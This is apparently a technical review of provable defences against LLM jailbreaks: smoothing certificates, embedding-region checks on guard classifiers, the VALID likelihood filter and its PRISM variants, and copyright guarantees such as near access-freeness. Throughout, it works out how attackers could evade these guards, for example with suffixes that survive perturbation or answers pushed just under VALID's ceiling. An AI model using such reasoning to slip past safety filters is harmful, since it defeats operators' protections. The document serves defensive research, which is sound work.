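In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24. The operator accepts ε = 0.05. The first curve falls to 5% at k = 5.49, so k is 6. At least six changes land in the suffix with probability 0.978, which gives θ ≥ 0.929. They recommend ten copies for a target of 95%. By the formula, two copies would meet that target, and ten give a harmless answer 99.998% of the time. With block changes, the same ε requires k = 28, which is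 more than the 24 characters the defence changes, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### A certificate fitted to known attacks

The definition of (k, ε)-instability applies to a single suffix, but the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives any number of changes and the other 19 never survive six. The average attack success rate after six changes is 5%, so an operator would set ε = 0.05 and calculate that the defence succeeds with probability 99.998%. But the defence always fails against the surviving suffix, which a competent attacker would use.

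The average also includes suffixes that never worked. The first curve gives a success rate of about 30% when extrapolated to zero changes, and 4.4% after six. If every suffix that works after six changes also worked at the start, then about one in seven of the initially successful suffixes still works, and an ε of 0.05 is too low for them.

An automated attack that produces ordinary language lost its effect more slowly under character changes and kept a higher residual success rate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say the fitted values may not apply to other attacks and models, and their threat model excludes an attacker who adapts to the defence. In one case in Pratap and colleagues' audit, which used fluent prompts, SmoothLLM's character changes raised the attack success rate.

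Apart from the small correction above, the formula correctly gives the bound for any suffix that is (k, ε)-unstable. But if ε is estimated from known attacks, the result is a forecast for attacks that resemble the sample. It can help an operator choose N against attacks already in circulation, but it cannot support a claim about unknown attacks, because attackers who have read about the defence will look for prompts that violate the instability assumption.

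### Two certificates from 2026

Two proposals from 2026 use smoothing again, which requires no assumptions about how attacks behave. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* covers prompts in which the attacker's only change is to replace up to R tokens of the user's query. The threat model also mentions insertions and deletions, but the proof counts only replacements. Each random copy of the query leaves k of its N tokens visible. The researchers fine-tune the model on such incomplete texts so that it can still recognise harmful requests.

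If the attacker replaces R tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability

$$\rho = \binom{N-R}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Let p_A be the share of copies that get the majority verdict and p_B the share that get the other verdict. The edits can lower p_A by up to 1 − ρ and raise p_B by the same amount, so they cannot change the majority verdict if p_A − p_B > 2 − 2ρ. The published condition, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, is too weak.

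A four-token query shows the error. Suppose each copy shows one token, and the model refuses if that token is one of the first three and complies if it is the fourth. Then p_A is 0.75. If an attacker replaces two of the first three tokens with words that the model accepts, the refusal rate falls to 0.25 and the verdict flips. Here ρ is 0.5, so the published condition is 0.5 > 0, which holds and wrongly certifies the original verdict. The correct condition is 0.5 > 1, which fails, so no certificate is issued.

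If each copy shows half of the tokens, the corrected radius is zero even for a model that classifies every copy correctly. The headline result, a fall in the success rate of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, comes from attack tests and doesn't depend on the certificate.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, cover word replacements in a shortened version of the text. A language model first ranks the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The system then makes copies in which synonyms replace randomly chosen words, groups the copies by meaning, discards all but the largest group, and takes a majority vote. The certificate says that the verdict survives d replacements among the n remaining words if

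$$p_A - p_B > 2\gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right),$$

where s is the number of words left unaltered in each copy and γ, between 0 and 1, stands for the stability of the synonym step.

This guarantee has several gaps. An attacker edits the original text, where changing one word may change the ranking and therefore several of the words that remain. The algorithm takes γ as an input, and a smaller γ gives a larger radius, so the certificate is only as reliable as the evidence for γ. In an example from Wang and colleagues, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a review changes a model's verdict from positive to mixed.

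That example also points to a problem in the proof. The usual argument requires edited words to be hidden completely, as they are with masking. A synonym of "polite" still reveals that the attacker replaced "thoughtful", so the altered copies of the two texts can differ even when the system replaces the edited word. Setting γ to its maximum of 1 doesn't fix this.

### Verifying regions of embedding space

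All of these certificates define a set of texts by counting changes to tokens or characters, which is a poor measure of meaning. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead define a region in the space of vectors that the classifier uses to represent prompts. A typical guard turns the whole prompt into one vector x, computes a score σ(w·x + b), where σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors, so the researchers draw a box around the vectors of known harmful prompts and check whether the guard would flag every point in the box.

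The answer takes one calculation. If coordinate i of the box runs from l_i to u_i, the lowest value of w·x + b is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b,$$

because each coordinate can take its worst value independently of the others. Since σ is increasing, the guard flags the whole box if σ(z_min) > τ. For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and let the box run from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. The worst corner is (1, 1), where the score is σ(1) = 0.73, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.5.

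Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 harmful prompts. The boxes failed for all three classifiers, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. These failures reveal less than they seem to, because running the classifiers on the known harmful prompts had already exposed misses. Some of those prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold, and a box drawn around a missed prompt must fail.

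They also fitted normal distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of the fitted probability lies above the threshold. The table compares this "coverage" with the share of 100 harmful test prompts that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Harmful test prompts caught | Fitted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% |

The coverage describes the fitted distribution. It can be higher or lower than the measured rate, so it isn't a sound lower bound on how many harmful prompts the guard catches. Lowering the threshold raises BERT's coverage to 100%, but the classifier then also flags 59 of 100 harmless test prompts.

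Even if a box passed, we would still not know which prompts fall inside it. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the held-out harmful prompts. Checking whether a new prompt is in the box requires running the classifier to get the prompt's vector, and a single multiplication then gives the score. The certificate therefore adds nothing to the classifier's own result for that prompt.

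The proof would be more useful if it also showed that every text in some described set, such as all paraphrases of a request, has its vector inside the box. It covers only the last step of the classifier, which in the case of Llama comes after dozens of transformer layers, and Kezins and colleagues leave the rest as an open problem. They point out that existing methods for tracking bounds through a whole transformer accumulate errors at each layer until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

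## Likelihood certificates that hold for every prompt

Smoothed guards and erase-and-check work only if the attacker's prompt is close to a harmful prompt that the guard already recognises, or contains one. Emde and colleagues obtain a bound for every prompt in V* by checking the answer instead, with a score that the prompt cannot influence.

Likelihood certificates are meant for services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers simple health questions for a national health service. Its operator wants it to refuse help with tax fraud, however the user phrases the request. Since the chatbot only has to discuss health, a second, much smaller model can learn what its answers should look like from health texts alone. Advice on tax fraud is very improbable under this small model. The system withholds any answer that is far less probable under the small model than under the chatbot's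 main model.

### Atomic and domain certificates

An atomic certificate is an upper bound on the probability of one particular output string y that holds for every prompt. For a system M,

$$\forall x \in V^*:\ M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y.$$

A domain certificate at level ε requires such a bound for every string in the forbidden set F, with no ε_y above ε:

$$\forall x \in V^*,\ \forall y \in F:\ M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon.$$

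The level of a domain certificate depends on the forbidden string with the weakest bound. The set of forbidden strings, F, is so large that the bounds can add up to more than 1 even if each is tiny.

F can leave out some off-topic outputs. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want the output and whether it could harm anyone. For a health chatbot, "The sky is blue" repeated three times can stay out of F because the answer to both questions is no, whereas instructions for tax fraud belong in it. An operator might also forbid love poems, although they are harmless, because users who want free poetry would increase its computing costs.

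Emde and colleagues know of no certificate better than the vacuous ε = 1 for a language model without a wrapper. A much better one is impossible for many strings, because a prompt that asks the model to repeat a sentence can make it almost certain to output that sentence.

### The VALID algorithm

Their algorithm, VALID, combines a main model L with a guide model G. They train G from scratch on permitted text only, and it computes the probability G(y) of an answer without receiving the prompt. The operator chooses a threshold of k bits per token and a maximum number of tries T. For each prompt x, the system goes through these steps:

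1. Draw an answer y from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute the log-likelihood ratio, log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)).
3. Release y if the ratio is at most kN.
4. Otherwise discard y and draw again. After T failed tries, abstain.

For every prompt x and every answer y other than the abstention message, the resulting system M satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

To prove this, fix a prompt x and an answer y. If the log ratio is above kN, the system discards y every time L produces it, so M(y | x) is zero and the bound holds. If the log ratio is at most kN, then rearranging gives

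$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, G(y).$$

In any one try, L produces y with probability L(y | x), which is at most the right-hand side. The system makes at most T tries, so it releases y with probability at most T times the right-hand side.

In the second case, the bound doesn't depend on the prompt. An attacker may be able to push L(y | x) anywhere between 0 and 1, but the system releases y only when this probability is below a ceiling that depends on y alone. The proof assumes nothing about L, the quality of G, or how the attacker found the prompt. The bound holds even if G is a poor guide, though it may then be vacuous or the system may be useless.

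The proof requires L(y | x) to be the probability with which the software draws y. If the software scored answers at temperature 1 but drew them at a lower temperature, it could produce some answers more often than the test allows for. VALID also needs a model that samples, because under greedy decoding the chosen answer has probability 1, and the system could release it only if 2^(kN)·G(y) were at least 1, which would make the bound vacuous.

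An ideal guide would give every forbidden string zero probability, so the bound would also be zero. The idea of comparing a model with a safer one comes from near access-freeness, a criterion researchers proposed in 2023 to protect copyrighted text.

### A worked example

This example uses two 10-token answers, one permitted and one forbidden, with k = 2 and T = 1. The per-token probabilities come from an illustration by Emde and colleagues.

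| | Permitted answer | Forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token under L | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token under G | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio per token | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Decision at k = 2 | release | discard |
| G(y) | about 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Bound for every prompt, 2²⁰·G(y) | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

With k = 2, the system releases an answer only if its geometric mean probability per token under L is at most four times that under G. The limit on the mean under L is 0.2 for the permitted answer and 0.04 for the forbidden one. So the system also discards a permitted answer if L assigns it too high a probability, which is one source of false rejections.

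An ordinary attack tries to make the desired answer more probable, which is the wrong strategy against VALID. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". Suppose the system discards it as an answer to "What does a cow drink?" Asking the system to repeat the sentence makes it even more probable under L, so the system discards it again. The question "Which animal drinks milk?" makes it less probable, because L could name many other animals, so the system may release it. An attacker does best by raising the probability to the ceiling without crossing it. For the forbidden answer in the table, the attacker would then succeed about once in 10¹⁴ requests.

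The bound depends strongly on length. If ḡ is the guide's average probability per token, the bound equals

$$T \cdot (2^k\, \bar g)^N,$$

which shrinks as answers get longer if ḡ is below 2^(−k), or 1/4 in the example. For text with ḡ = 0.01, a forbidden answer of 100 tokens has a bound of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but one of two tokens has a bound of only 0.0016. VALID therefore gives little protection against very short answers, such as a "yes" to a question that should have had no answer.

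The threshold also has to grow with the length of the answer. The permitted answer has 10 tokens and a log ratio of one bit per token, or 10 bits in total. A similar answer of 100 tokens would have 100 bits, so a fixed threshold of 20 bits would release the first answer and discard the second.

### The model inside the wrapper

VALID's bound is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' theorem that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out a model's bad behaviour, because the theorem concerns a model such as L rather than the wrapped system M. VALID leaves L unchanged, so an attacker may well find a prompt after which L almost always gives the forbidden answer. M then discards that answer because its probability under L is so high.

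An atomic certificate also covers only one exact string, so a certified system could still give forbidden answers often if each answer was different and individually improbable.

### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains. All three guides use the architecture of GPT-2 and are far smaller than the main models.

| Permitted domain | Main model L | Guide G | Forbidden test data |
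|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned on the plays | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, sentence pairs from a reasoning test, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned on such news | 109.3 million parameters | News on other subjects, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters | Answers to general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, without medical topics |

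In the first two experiments, the researchers split 256-token texts in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the answer. They trained the medical guide on about 200,000 question–answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research, and then on answers that Llama had written to such questions. Training took about two hours on eight GPUs.

The researchers set k so that the system refused 10% of permitted test answers. At this false rejection rate, 95% of the forbidden samples in each experiment had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

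An operator would more likely start from a required ε and then measure the false rejection rate that results. To do this, the researchers chose k so that the highest bound for any forbidden answer in the test data was exactly ε. In the medical experiment with a single try, ε = 10⁻⁵ led to a false rejection rate of 15%.

Emde and colleagues also measured how certification affects accuracy on the PubMedQA benchmark, where the main model answers yes, no or maybe. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID would also release the dataset's longer reference answer. Accuracy was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The stricter certificate reduced the number of correct answers by about a third, and its ε is close to the 10⁻⁹ they estimated for a service with 10 requests a second.

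Results were much worse on medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark. The system scored 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate excludes nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. It scored 65% with a looser threshold. The guide was trained on research questions, and it gave some exam answers about as little probability as forbidden text. Emde and colleagues expect training the guide on exam-style answers to help.

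More tries also reduce false rejections, but allowing T tries makes the bound T times as large. With five tries, the false rejection rate roughly halved for thresholds above k = 2. If every medical question had the same 10% chance of rejection on each try, five tries would have cut the rate to 0.001%. The much smaller reduction suggests that the system rejects nearly every answer to certain questions.

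The guide could not simply replace the main model. On an artificial number-sorting task, a small model trained only on permitted examples produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger model with broader training.

### What a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ excludes

A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of one exact wording is weaker than it looks, because long answers are rarely that likely anyway. The answers in the first two experiments have 128 tokens, and an answer of that length exceeds 10⁻¹⁰ only if its tokens have an average probability above 0.83.

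A filter with no guide could release an answer y if L(y | x) is at most 10⁻¹⁰ and discard it otherwise. With a single try, no string can have a probability above 10⁻¹⁰ after any prompt. This filter has a domain certificate at 10⁻¹⁰ for every possible F, yet it would release most long answers, including long instructions for tax fraud. A small ε is therefore not enough to show that a system stays on topic.

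Emde and colleagues also report the constriction ratio, which is the best bound for L divided by the bound for M. Because L has only a vacuous bound, they replace it with the probability L gives the answer after an ordinary prompt, which understates the improvement. In the medical experiment, at a false rejection rate of 10%, the median ratio for forbidden answers was about 10²⁴, and 99% of the ratios were above 10⁶. With a single try, VALID discards an answer exactly when the ratio is above 1, so it would have discarded at least 99% of these answers.

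These answers came from the SQuAD dataset. When Llama wrote its own answers to the off-topic questions, a tenth of the ratios were 10⁻⁸ or lower, so VALID would have released at least a tenth of the answers. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with the published medical guide. VALID released 9.5% of the off-topic answers that Llama wrote and refused 9.4% of the medical ones. This test involved no attacks, and the releases did not violate the certificate because each released answer was improbable on its own.

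### Forbidden answers outside the sample

Anyone who has the guide can compute the atomic certificate exactly for a given string. The domain certificate needs the largest bound over all of F, which nobody can list. Emde and colleagues instead use a finite sample of forbidden answers, and their project page describes the 10⁻¹⁰ certificate as based on such a sample. The largest bound in a sample cannot exceed the largest in F, so any error from sampling makes the system look safer than it is.

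If 1,000 forbidden answers drawn independently from some source all have bounds below ε, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the answers from that source have bounds of ε or more. This statistic is useful for ordinary traffic, but an attacker would look for the exceptions.

The choice of sample also matters. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues left out forbidden answers shorter than 10 tokens and ambiguous ones such as "10 million people every year", which could describe a disease. In the news experiment, they replaced the maximum with the 99.99th percentile because meaningless strings that repeat a place name had the highest probabilities under both models.

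Zhang and colleagues tested the medical guide on 1,000 real chatbot conversations about other subjects. VALID still separated these well from medical answers. A randomly chosen forbidden answer had a higher log ratio per token than a randomly chosen permitted one about 97% of the time (this figure is called the AUC). But VALID had to reject more than half of the medical answers to get any domain certificate with ε below 1. Because ε is a maximum over all the forbidden answers tested, a single one with a high probability under the guide is enough to make ε large, although it hardly affects the AUC.

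Their PubMedQA scores for VALID were also much lower than the original scores, at 31.8% for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 0.4% for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. More varied forbidden text probably explains much of the difference, since adding texts to the sample can only raise the maximum and force k down.

Zhang and colleagues propose PRISM, a method for building a better guide. It fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose model, on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the guide's probabilities for the medical answers and lowers them for the others. Another, PRISM-BC, replaces the guide's probability with a classifier's score. In their tests, the main model scored 72.5% without a certificate.

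| Guide | PubMedQA score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | At ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The bound is still sound when G is a classifier's score rather than a probability, because the proof only requires that G be positive and not depend on the prompt. This makes the result for PRISM-BC hard to interpret, because a score that is the same for every answer of a given length also gives a sound bound, much like the filter without a guide. Unlike a classifier's scores, a language model's probabilities add up to at most 1 over all strings, which limits how many strings can have large bounds. The better evidence for PRISM-BC is its AUC as a detector, which was 0.998 or more on two collections of conversations that were not in its training data.

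### What the guide cannot distinguish

The guide does not receive the prompt, so it cannot check whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax chatbot, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, but terrible advice on how often to shower. They suggest fine-tuning the main model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the guide would receive the word "shower". Zhang and colleagues, whose method has the same weakness, call this a partial remedy. It depends on the main model repeating the subject, which a prompt may be able to prevent. Even if the model does repeat it, the certificate cannot cover answers that don't fit the question, because F contains only answers, not question-answer pairs.

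The guide is also poor at recognising answers that are on topic but wrong, so a health chatbot can have a valid domain certificate and still give dangerous health advice. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that two sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings may look alike to a small guide, and that VALID can probably stop a model from discussing other subjects but not align it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers in PubMedQA and having a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. The AUC for VALID fell to 0.80, below the 0.84 achieved with a general model with no fine-tuning as the guide. PRISM-BC reached 0.92.

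A third weakness is that an attacker might get the main model to copy text that the guide rates as probable into its answer, alongside the forbidden content. Emde and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that this would be difficult, because the attacker learns only whether the system released an answer, and because a guide with no knowledge of bombs is extremely unlikely to give a high probability to correct instructions for building one.

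The certificate still holds for the combined answer, but it may be much weaker. Each token multiplies the bound by 2^k times the guide's probability for that token, so every token with a guide probability above 2^(−k) raises the bound. At k = 5.35, the threshold that best separated medical from other answers, 2^(−k) is about 1/41, and tokens in predictable medical phrases could easily exceed it. Testing only forbidden answers that are entirely off topic does not reveal this effect. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder mixture, mathematics problems written as medical stories. VALID gave bounds below 1 for these only when it rejected at least 30% of medical answers.

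### A domain as wide as a general assistant's

All of these experiments use a narrow domain. The theorem would also hold for a general assistant, but the guide would have to learn from everything the assistant may say, so its probabilities would distinguish much less between permitted and forbidden text. A general language model gives high probabilities to fluent text on any subject. Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case by using Llama-3.2-1B as the guide without fine-tuning. Its AUC for separating medical from other answers was 0.29, worse than the 0.5 expected from chance.

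Withholding the prompt from the guide is also a bigger disadvantage when the domain is wider. Suppose the assistant covers a million equally common topics. The main model can use the prompt to identify the topic, but the guide has to spread its probability over all of them, which adds about 20 bits to the log ratio of a permitted answer. To compensate for a 10-token answer, the operator would have to raise k by two bits, which makes the bound for every 10-token answer about a million times larger.

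Tasks such as proofreading are even harder, because the answer mostly repeats the user's own text. The main model might give each token a probability of 0.9, while the guide, which has not been given that text, gives it only 0.01, so the log ratio is 6.5 bits per token. If the threshold is high enough to release the corrected text, a forbidden 10-token answer with the same guide probabilities would have a bound of about 0.35.

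False rejections may also affect some user groups and topics more than others. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) lists this risk for another method that keeps a model on topic using only permitted data.

An operator could train a separate guide for each permitted subject and release an answer if any guide accepts it. The bound for each string would then be the largest of the individual guides' bounds, so forbidden text would have to be improbable under every guide. Text about tax fraud would probably have a low probability under a chemistry guide but not under an accounting guide, and the chemistry guide might assign a recipe for a toxic gas about the same probability as permitted text.

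## From one answer to a whole class of answers

An operator who forbids advice on tax fraud wants to exclude it in every wording, but VALID bounds the probability of each wording separately. If 47 words of an answer each have one acceptable synonym, the answer has 2^47 versions, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Even with a bound of 10⁻¹⁴ on each version, their total probability could still be 1. The same problem applies to a password, which has only one spelling but can appear in many different answers.

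### Adding up the bounds

The quantity to bound is h(x), the probability that the answer falls anywhere in F. With a threshold of k bits per token and T tries, adding up VALID's atomic bounds gives

$$h(x) \;\le\; \sum_{y \in F} T\, 2^{kN_y}\, G(y) \;=\; T \sum_{n} 2^{kn}\, G(F_n).$$

Here N_y is the length of y, Fₙ is the set of forbidden strings with n tokens, and G(Fₙ) is the probability that the guide, writing by itself, produces one of them. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so a small value would establish the claim for every prompt. Emde and colleagues mention this sum but call it intractable.

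Even if someone could compute G(Fₙ), the factor 2^(kn) would remain. The table shows how small G(Fₙ) must be for the bound for answers of a given length to fall below 1 with a single try.

| Threshold | Answers of 10 tokens | Answers of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per token | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 5.35 bits per token | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| 20 bits for the whole answer | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The value 5.35 comes from the medical experiment. The theorem uses powers of 2, so k is measured in bits, but the published algorithm gives no base for its logarithm. If the software used natural logarithms, 5.35 would equal 7.7 bits, and G(F₁₀₀) would have to be below 10⁻²³².

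The sum is large partly because the proof is wasteful, but also because forbidden answers can be likely as a group. In the earlier example, k is 2 and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01 in the 10-token forbidden statement and 0.05 in permitted text. Suppose that after some prompt the main model is almost certain to begin with the forbidden statement, then adds 90 tokens of varied permitted text, giving each a probability of 0.1. The statement adds about 66 bits to the log ratio and the remaining text adds 90, for a total of 156. This is below the limit of 200, so VALID releases the answer. It also releases all the other likely continuations, so h(x) is close to 1. Yet the atomic certificate for each complete answer is about 10⁻⁷⁷, which is correct because no single continuation is likely.

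A threshold of k bits for the whole answer avoids this. The same addition then gives

$$h(x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{k} \cdot G(F).$$

With k = 20 and one try, the bound is about a million times G(F). In the example, the probability that the guide begins an answer with the forbidden statement is 10⁻²⁰, so answers that begin this way have a total probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴, however they continue.

The drawback is that the system discards long answers. In the example, permitted text adds one bit per token, so the system would discard typical permitted answers longer than 20 tokens. Raising k to 100 would let answers of 100 tokens through, but the factor would then be 10³⁰, which would make the bound vacuous again.

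Neither class-level bound is useful if G is a classifier's score, as in PRISM-BC, because the scores in F could add up to an extremely large number.

### Near access-freeness

Permitted answers use up so many bits partly because the guide doesn't receive the prompt. Emde and colleagues modelled VALID on a copyright guarantee in which both models receive it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit how often a model reproduces works from its training data. For each copyrighted work C they assume a safe model, safe_C, which developers trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

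$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\, \mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

Adding this up over any set E of outputs gives

$$p(E \mid x) \le 2^{k}\, \mathrm{safe}_C(E \mid x).$$

E can be the set of all texts substantially similar to C, so the guarantee covers a whole class of answers. The budget of k bits applies to the entire output, and the factor 2^k doesn't grow with the output's length.

However, the right-hand side still contains x. If a user pastes C into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will also produce C, and the guarantee allows p to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes copyrighted text into it. But it is a serious limitation for a safety guarantee, because proving that h(x) is small for every prompt would first require proving the same about the safe model.

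Their simplest algorithm splits the training data into two halves so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each half. It then gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Each memorised text has probability zero under the other model, so the combined model never produces either. These smaller probabilities add up to 1/2, so rescaling doubles them, which makes k one bit.

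Another algorithm, CP-k, is closer to VALID. It draws answers from any model p until it finds one for which the log ratio between p and each safe model is at most k. If a draw passes with probability ν, the guarantee holds with k + log₂(1/ν) bits. The guarantee is therefore weaker for prompts where few answers pass. VALID instead abstains after T failed tries, so the corresponding factor in its guarantee is never more than T.

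*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies the idea to safety. Its algorithm combines several models and either releases an answer or abstains. The algorithm's risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which ones those are. The safe models' outputs have to overlap, and the bound is again relative to those models' behaviour.

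### When the budget depends on the prompt

In the algorithm with two halves, k depends on how much the two models disagree after a given prompt, and it can become very large. Cohen (2025) gives an extreme example in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*. Suppose one model always returns a particular poem when a prompt describes the poem's ideas. The other model has never seen the poem and gives it, like every other text, a tiny positive probability. After such a prompt, the smaller of the two probabilities is zero for every text except the poem, so rescaling raises the poem's probability to 1. The theorem still holds, but k is so large that the bound on the poem's probability is 1.

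Cohen designed this training method to produce the effect, but memorisation in ordinary models produces a milder version of it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) gives an example in which one model assigns a memorised token a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each, while another model assigns all ten 0.1. The smaller probabilities for each token add up to 0.19, which amounts to log₂(1/0.19), or 2.4 bits, for one token and 72 bits for thirty such tokens. Segal and colleagues also showed in attack tests that earlier methods of this kind can be highly vulnerable to training data extraction.

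Their alternative compares each token's probability with the model's typical token probability, and replaces all but a few of these relative values with those of a shared base model. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude smaller, but they apply to relative probabilities. Converting them back to ordinary probabilities introduces the ratio of the two models' typical probabilities, so the bound on sets of outputs doesn't carry over unchanged. Segal and colleagues instead prove a limit on what an attacker can learn about the training data, under further assumptions.

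Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, concluded after numerical experiments that the criterion is hard to use as a measure of substantial similarity.

### Budgets per token and per answer

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) spreads the budget over the tokens. For each token, it mixes the probabilities of a safe model and a more capable "risky" one, and stays as close to the risky model as the current allowance permits. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. In tests, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the risky model and the safe one.

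The guarantee has the same weakness as VALID's per-token threshold. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) calculated that a 200-token answer has a budget of about 866 bits at the recommended setting. The safe model typically gives a 50-token excerpt from a protected book a probability of about 2⁻²³⁰, so a budget of about 230 bits is enough to let that probability rise to 1. The budget was too large to exclude any of the 758 passages tested. In experiments on nine pairs of models, near-verbatim copying began only at budgets so large that the certificate already guaranteed nothing.

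A sixth of the recommended allowance gives 144 bits, but the bound on the typical excerpt is still 63%. He and colleagues limit the average log ratio over all answers, not the largest one, so a model can meet the 144-bit limit with a log ratio of 230 bits on 63% of its answers and almost zero on the others.

Vijayavallabh proposes a method whose budget doesn't grow with length: draw n complete answers from the safe model and release one of them, chosen by any rule. If the released answer is in a set E, then at least one of the n drafts was in E, so

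$$\Pr[\text{released answer} \in E] \;\le\; n \cdot \mathrm{safe}(E \mid x).$$

With 64 drafts, the factor is 64, or six bits, for an answer of any length. The bound on the typical excerpt falls from 63% to about 10⁻⁶⁸. Each choice among 64 options multiplies the factor by 64, so choosing among 64 continuations after every ten tokens would raise it to 120 bits over 200 tokens.

The method multiplies whatever the safe model already does wrong. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on protected passages, selection among 64 drafts increased their copying by a factor of up to seven, within the permitted factor of 64.

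Selection also cannot give the safe model abilities it lacks. A majority vote over 32 drafts raised the score of Comma-7B, a model trained on openly licensed text, from 32% to 55% on school mathematics problems. But on trivia questions, selection scored 19%, while *Anchored Decoding* scored 62% with a budget so large that it was just using the risky model.

### One failure a year

Ten requests a second make about 3.2 × 10⁸ requests a year. If h(x) is at most ε for every prompt, the expected number of forbidden answers in a year is at most 3.2 × 10⁸ · ε. Keeping this bound to one requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Emde and colleagues recommend roughly 10⁻⁹ for such a service. That would be right for a bound on the probability of the whole forbidden set, but they apply it to a domain certificate, which bounds the probability of each string separately.

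One string with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear about once in three years. A thousand such strings could together appear 315 times a year. To guarantee at most one expected failure a year by counting alone, the operator would have to keep the probability of each string in F below 3 × 10⁻⁹ divided by the number of strings in F. For 10¹⁴ wordings, the limit per string is 3 × 10⁻²³. If F might contain any 100-token string over a vocabulary of 128,000, the limit is about 10⁻⁵¹⁹.

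Even with the correct bound, an average of one expected failure a year can mean a 63% chance of at least one failure in any given year. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

An attacker's retries count the same as any other requests. Over N requests, the attacker's chance of success is at most N · ε, where ε already includes VALID's factor T for the tries within each request.

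A bound on the whole class lets an operator calculate the effect of a rate limit. With ε = 3 × 10⁻⁹, an attacker limited to 1,000 requests a day has at most about a 0.1% chance of success in a year. With a bound on single strings, the operator would also need to know how many strings F contains.

### When small leaks combine

Even a bound on the whole class doesn't cover content that a user assembles from several permitted answers, and neither does near access-freeness. Cohen proves that for every k > 0 there are k-near access-free models from which a user can reconstruct the entire training set with probability above 99%. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k.

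For k = 1, let the safe model answer every prompt with a random bit, and let the deployed model answer prompt number i with the i-th bit of the training data. The deployed model gives the correct bit probability 1, exactly twice the safe model's 1/2, so it satisfies the definition. Yet a user who asks for every bit in turn gets all the data. With a smaller k, the model can favour the correct bit only slightly, so the user has to repeat each query many times and take the majority answer. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which covers one output at a time.

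Some guarantees don't even carry over from single tokens to a complete answer. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) constructs a model that perfectly satisfies a rule for crediting sources at every token but violates it for the text as a whole.

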